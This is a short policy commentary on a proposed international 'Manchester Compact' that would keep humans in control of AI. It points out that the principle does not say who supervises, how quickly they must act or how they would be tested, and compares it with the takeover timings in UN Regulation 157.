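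Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

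The first principle describes a supervisor with an override, but it doesn't specify who will watch, how quickly they must be able to act, what training they need or how anyone will test them. It also leaves open what happens if stopping a system is itself dangerous. "We" might mean a programmer with a permission request on the screen, a safety team at an AI company or a government that can order a company to stop training a model. These people would need very different information and powers. Burnham's request for control "at every level" suggests he meant all three, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

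Burnham presented the principles in a speech as the start of a conversation, and they should not be judged as a finished regulation. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. UN Regulation 157 applied the same general idea to driving by setting a number of seconds for each step of a takeover. AI agents will need similarly specific rules before an inspector can tell whether a company has complied.
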